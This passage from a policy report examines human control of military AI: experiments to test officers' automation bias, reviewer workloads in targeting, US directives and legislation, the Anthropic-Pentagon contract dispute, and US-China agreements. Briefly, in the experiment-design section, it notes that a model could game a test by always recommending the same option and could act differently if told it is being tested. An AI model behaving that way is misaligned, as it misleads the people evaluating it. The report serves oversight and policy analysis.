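None of these studies included a staff that could question the model's advice, so they cannot show whether officers would reject a reckless option or accept it because of automation bias. The Pentagon could test this by running the same crisis with two sets of staff teams, one with the model and one without, and comparing the plans that reach the commander. Officers would use their normal software and documents, since Jensen and colleagues point out that these can change how a model behaves. They could also take actions that the menus left out, such as asking for another satellite pass, consulting Tokyo or waiting an hour.

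Restraint would need to be the better choice in some scenarios and invite attack in others. Otherwise a model could score well by always recommending the same thing. The model's instructions should not mention a test, and the researchers should repeat each request with changes that should not affect its answer, such as a different order of reports.

Such an experiment would be expensive. If teams without the model proposed a nuclear threat in 10% of cases and teams with it in 20%, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each team could play several crises, but its decisions would resemble one another, so ten crises played by one team would provide less information than one crisis played by each of ten teams.

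Automated tests are far cheaper than staff exercises and could run every time a model changes. They could reveal that a new model answers very differently from the one officers are used to, though they would not predict what a staff would do. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, which would leave time for automated tests but probably not for hundreds of staff exercises.

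## Human control and agreements between Washington and Beijing

Officials in both countries promise that people will stay in control of military AI. Human control means people decide on the use of force, with enough information and time to judge. Whether an arrangement meets that standard depends on the weapon and how fast events move.

### Three degrees of control

A person can be "in the loop" and approve each action, or "on the loop" and able to stop a system that acts alone. Or people can set rules beforehand, such as the area, the hours and the kinds of target, and leave the system to apply them. An arrangement that is sensible for one task can be reckless for another:

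| | Missile interception, 30 seconds | 340 strikes a day | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Too slow if several missiles arrive together | Works if there are enough reviewers | The minimum, but weak if all the evidence comes from one system |
| A person can intervene | Works only if the crew spots a mistake in seconds | Targets that nobody opens go ahead | A broken link could let a mistaken launch go ahead |
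| People set the rules beforehand | Often the only workable form | May suit warships in a defined area, but not buildings whose use can change | Retaliation that nobody may be able to stop |

A supersonic missile flying just above the sea at 900 metres per second appears on a warship's radar about 27 km away, 30 seconds before impact. If four missiles arrive together and the crew needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the crew would approve the fourth shot 10 seconds after impact. A sailor watching an automatic system has the same 30 seconds to stop it. Officers therefore exercise most of their control earlier, when they decide whether to switch on automatic fire and which airliner routes to exclude.

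A target list leaves more time for human review. At 340 targets a day, roughly the pace in Iran, one commander working a ten-hour shift would have less than two minutes for each target. Twelve reviewers sharing the list would have about 21 minutes per target. Human control over targeting therefore depends heavily on staff numbers, and the Pentagon values Maven partly because it needs so few people.

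In a nuclear crisis, human approval may not amount to control. If a leader has six minutes to decide, and the same software produced the warning, the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the list of options, the leader can do little more than accept or reject the software's conclusion.

### Approval without judgment

Suppose seven of the 340 targets are mistakes. Reviewers who spend two minutes on each target might catch one mistake and let six wrong strikes through every day. Reviewers who spend 20 minutes and check a second source might catch six and let one through. Both groups could truthfully report that a person had approved every strike. American commanders also approved the strike that hit the school in Minab, reportedly despite warnings that the information was out of date.

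*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists the erosion of human oversight and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons. These risks make each other worse, because people who have stopped checking the software are less likely to notice when it is operating in unfamiliar conditions.

Targeting staffs could measure whether reviewers really use their judgment, which a required signature alone does not show. They could plant known errors in exercises and report to Congress how many the reviewers caught. Airport security software tests screeners in the same way, by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images.

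### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each shot, and it does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

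Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive a review when the military need is urgent.

The directive covers weapon systems, but much of the AI described so far only proposes targets or plans. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then apply to the stage where software most influences the choice of target, though this could also slow down updates. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions, because people often confuse semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets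 an operator has selected, with weapons that choose targets under supervision.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum also requires a yearly review. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could pose to American and allied forces. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing or restricted commanders' use of their own judgment.

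Separate policies cover nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision. The provision does not ban any particular system. Guerra (2025) recommends writing a human-in-the-loop requirement into federal law.

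In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

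For conventional weapons, the draft would spell out what "appropriate" judgment requires. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a system, and a fail-safe that lets them take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses. These records would make it easier to investigate a mistaken strike. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It relies on one office for realistic testing, and the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

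On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text it had negotiated with the House. Committee provisions often change in such negotiations, and only the version that becomes law will bind the Pentagon.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

A company can also use its contract terms to limit what the military does with its AI. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later.

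Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose but that a company should not dictate how the military uses its tools within the law.

The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, designated the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The ban covered business "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which called the government's record justifying these actions "slim".

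The case went through two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Anthropic (2026) states in a legal brief that the California court suspended one designation on 26 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, summarises the majority's view that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

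On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas described Anthropic's model as "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested that this gave the Pentagon reason to see the model as a risk. Anthropic saw the same unreliability as a reason not to let the model fire weapons by itself.

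The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government but not a software company's management, and that commanders need to know a tool will not become unavailable in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's best argument is that limiting the military to "lawful" uses restricts little where there is little law. Directive 3000.09, for example, is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite.

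One company's refusal also has limited effect when the Pentagon can buy from several other suppliers. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

### China's position and the 2024 statement

China also says it wants people to stay in control. Its delegate promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration.

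In United Nations talks, China has supported a ban on a narrowly defined set of autonomous weapons. A paper it submitted in 2022 describes unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone swarm that an officer could call off would not fit that description. China has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so it is hard to compare what its diplomats say with what the PLA requires.

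The main agreement between the two countries is a statement from the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for care in developing military AI, but in terms too general to test.

The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention software that reports an attack, recommends a response or chooses targets, and it does not cover conventional targeting or missile defence. Maven could propose a conventional strike on a DF-26 base, or Golden Dome's software could fire interceptors without human approval, and neither would breach the statement.

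The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. It may hold anyway, because neither leader has much to gain from giving up the launch decision. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggests extending the commitment to other nuclear powers and working out how to implement and verify it. France and the United Kingdom have already made similar statements.

### Talks in 2025 and 2026

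The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but made little progress over the next two years. China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported the following May that the leaders had not discussed AI in depth and that no talks had followed.

Talks on AI then moved faster. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September, when Xi visited Washington, to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. According to China's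 account of the visit, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The next session of the dialogue was due by November, but it is not publicly clear whether it took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced an agreement on military AI in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second version is much weaker, because a president could order a campaign and leave every later strike to software.

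The first version, read literally, would rule out automatic defences that both countries' warships already use, so neither military is likely to have accepted it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Proposals for further agreements

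Unofficial talks have produced more detailed ideas. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts in a "Track II" dialogue, which has no official negotiators. Sisson and Xiao present views from the two delegations in separate contributions, both titled *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Official and unofficial proposals mostly fall into six groups.

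**Incidents involving autonomous systems.** In 2014 the United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but they wrote those rules with human crews in mind. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. New rules could set safe distances for drones and a procedure for returning lost ones.

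Such rules would reduce the risk that a commander mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Radar and cameras can show whether a drone kept its distance, but not whether software or a remote pilot was steering it. Beijing might refuse because agreeing would seem to accept American surveillance near its coast. Washington might not want to limit how it trains with the drones it would need in the Taiwan Strait.

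**Notification of tests.** China notified the United States before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024. A broader agreement could cover launches of large drone swarms and Golden Dome tests, so that neither side's warning system registers a test as an attack. Satellites can detect missile launches and large exercises, but not a test of targeting software on a server.

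Both militaries might object that advance notice lets the other side know when to collect data. China would have a particular reason to worry about announcing its missile tests, because recordings of its warheads and decoys could help train American defences to tell them apart.

The two governments could go beyond the 2024 statement by naming functions that software may not perform alone, such as confirming a nuclear attack or raising the alert level of nuclear forces. Such limits would reduce the risk that a false report passes through several automated steps before a person questions it. CNAS recommends moving discussions of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could work out the details.

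Compliance with an agreement would be almost impossible to check. Inspectors would need access to each side's most secret networks, and a government could change the software after they left. Either side might also refuse an agreement because AI could detect an attack sooner and give its leaders more time to decide. China has been reluctant to discuss its smaller nuclear force in detail, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks in response to American weapons sales to Taiwan.

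A hotline call could help correct a false report, such as the one that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026, before anyone acts on it. Regular test calls make it easy to check whether the other side answers, but not whether it tells the truth. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

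Chinese officials have long worried that crisis channels encourage American forces to take more risks near China. American officials may doubt the value of a line that Beijing leaves unanswered when it is angry. Software can now imitate a leader's voice, so the two sides would also need a way to confirm who is speaking, and coded text would be safer than an ordinary call.

The two governments use different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Researchers normally use that term for a future AI far more capable than people, so a Chinese official who read the American text literally might not think the channel covered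 a faulty drone.

The American and Chinese Track II teams decided to write parallel glossaries, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). But Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that the teams had not agreed on a common glossary, and that the American terms did not include "meaningful human control". Common definitions would reduce misunderstandings in a crisis, and anyone could check whether official statements used them. However, both governments have reason to keep some terms vague. A precise definition of human control might commit Washington to having people approve strikes it wants to automate, or force Beijing to admit that its proposed ban covers very few weapons.

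*Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author and published by Brookings in September 2026, proposes steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such an understanding could make each side less likely to assume the worst about the other's software. For example, both might accept AI that checks whether a target is near a hospital, but not AI that can order an attack on a nuclear command post.

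Outsiders could see some violations in a war, but they would struggle to prove that software had made the decision. Washington might fear that it would follow such a list more strictly than Beijing would. Beijing's distrust of American technology policy is another obstacle. Xiao writes that the United States has tightened export controls and restricted technology transfers in the name of national security.

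Some improvements do not need an agreement. *Preventing Blind Trust* also suggests that each country train its own commanders better. The United States could test its reviewers with planted errors even if the PLA did not.
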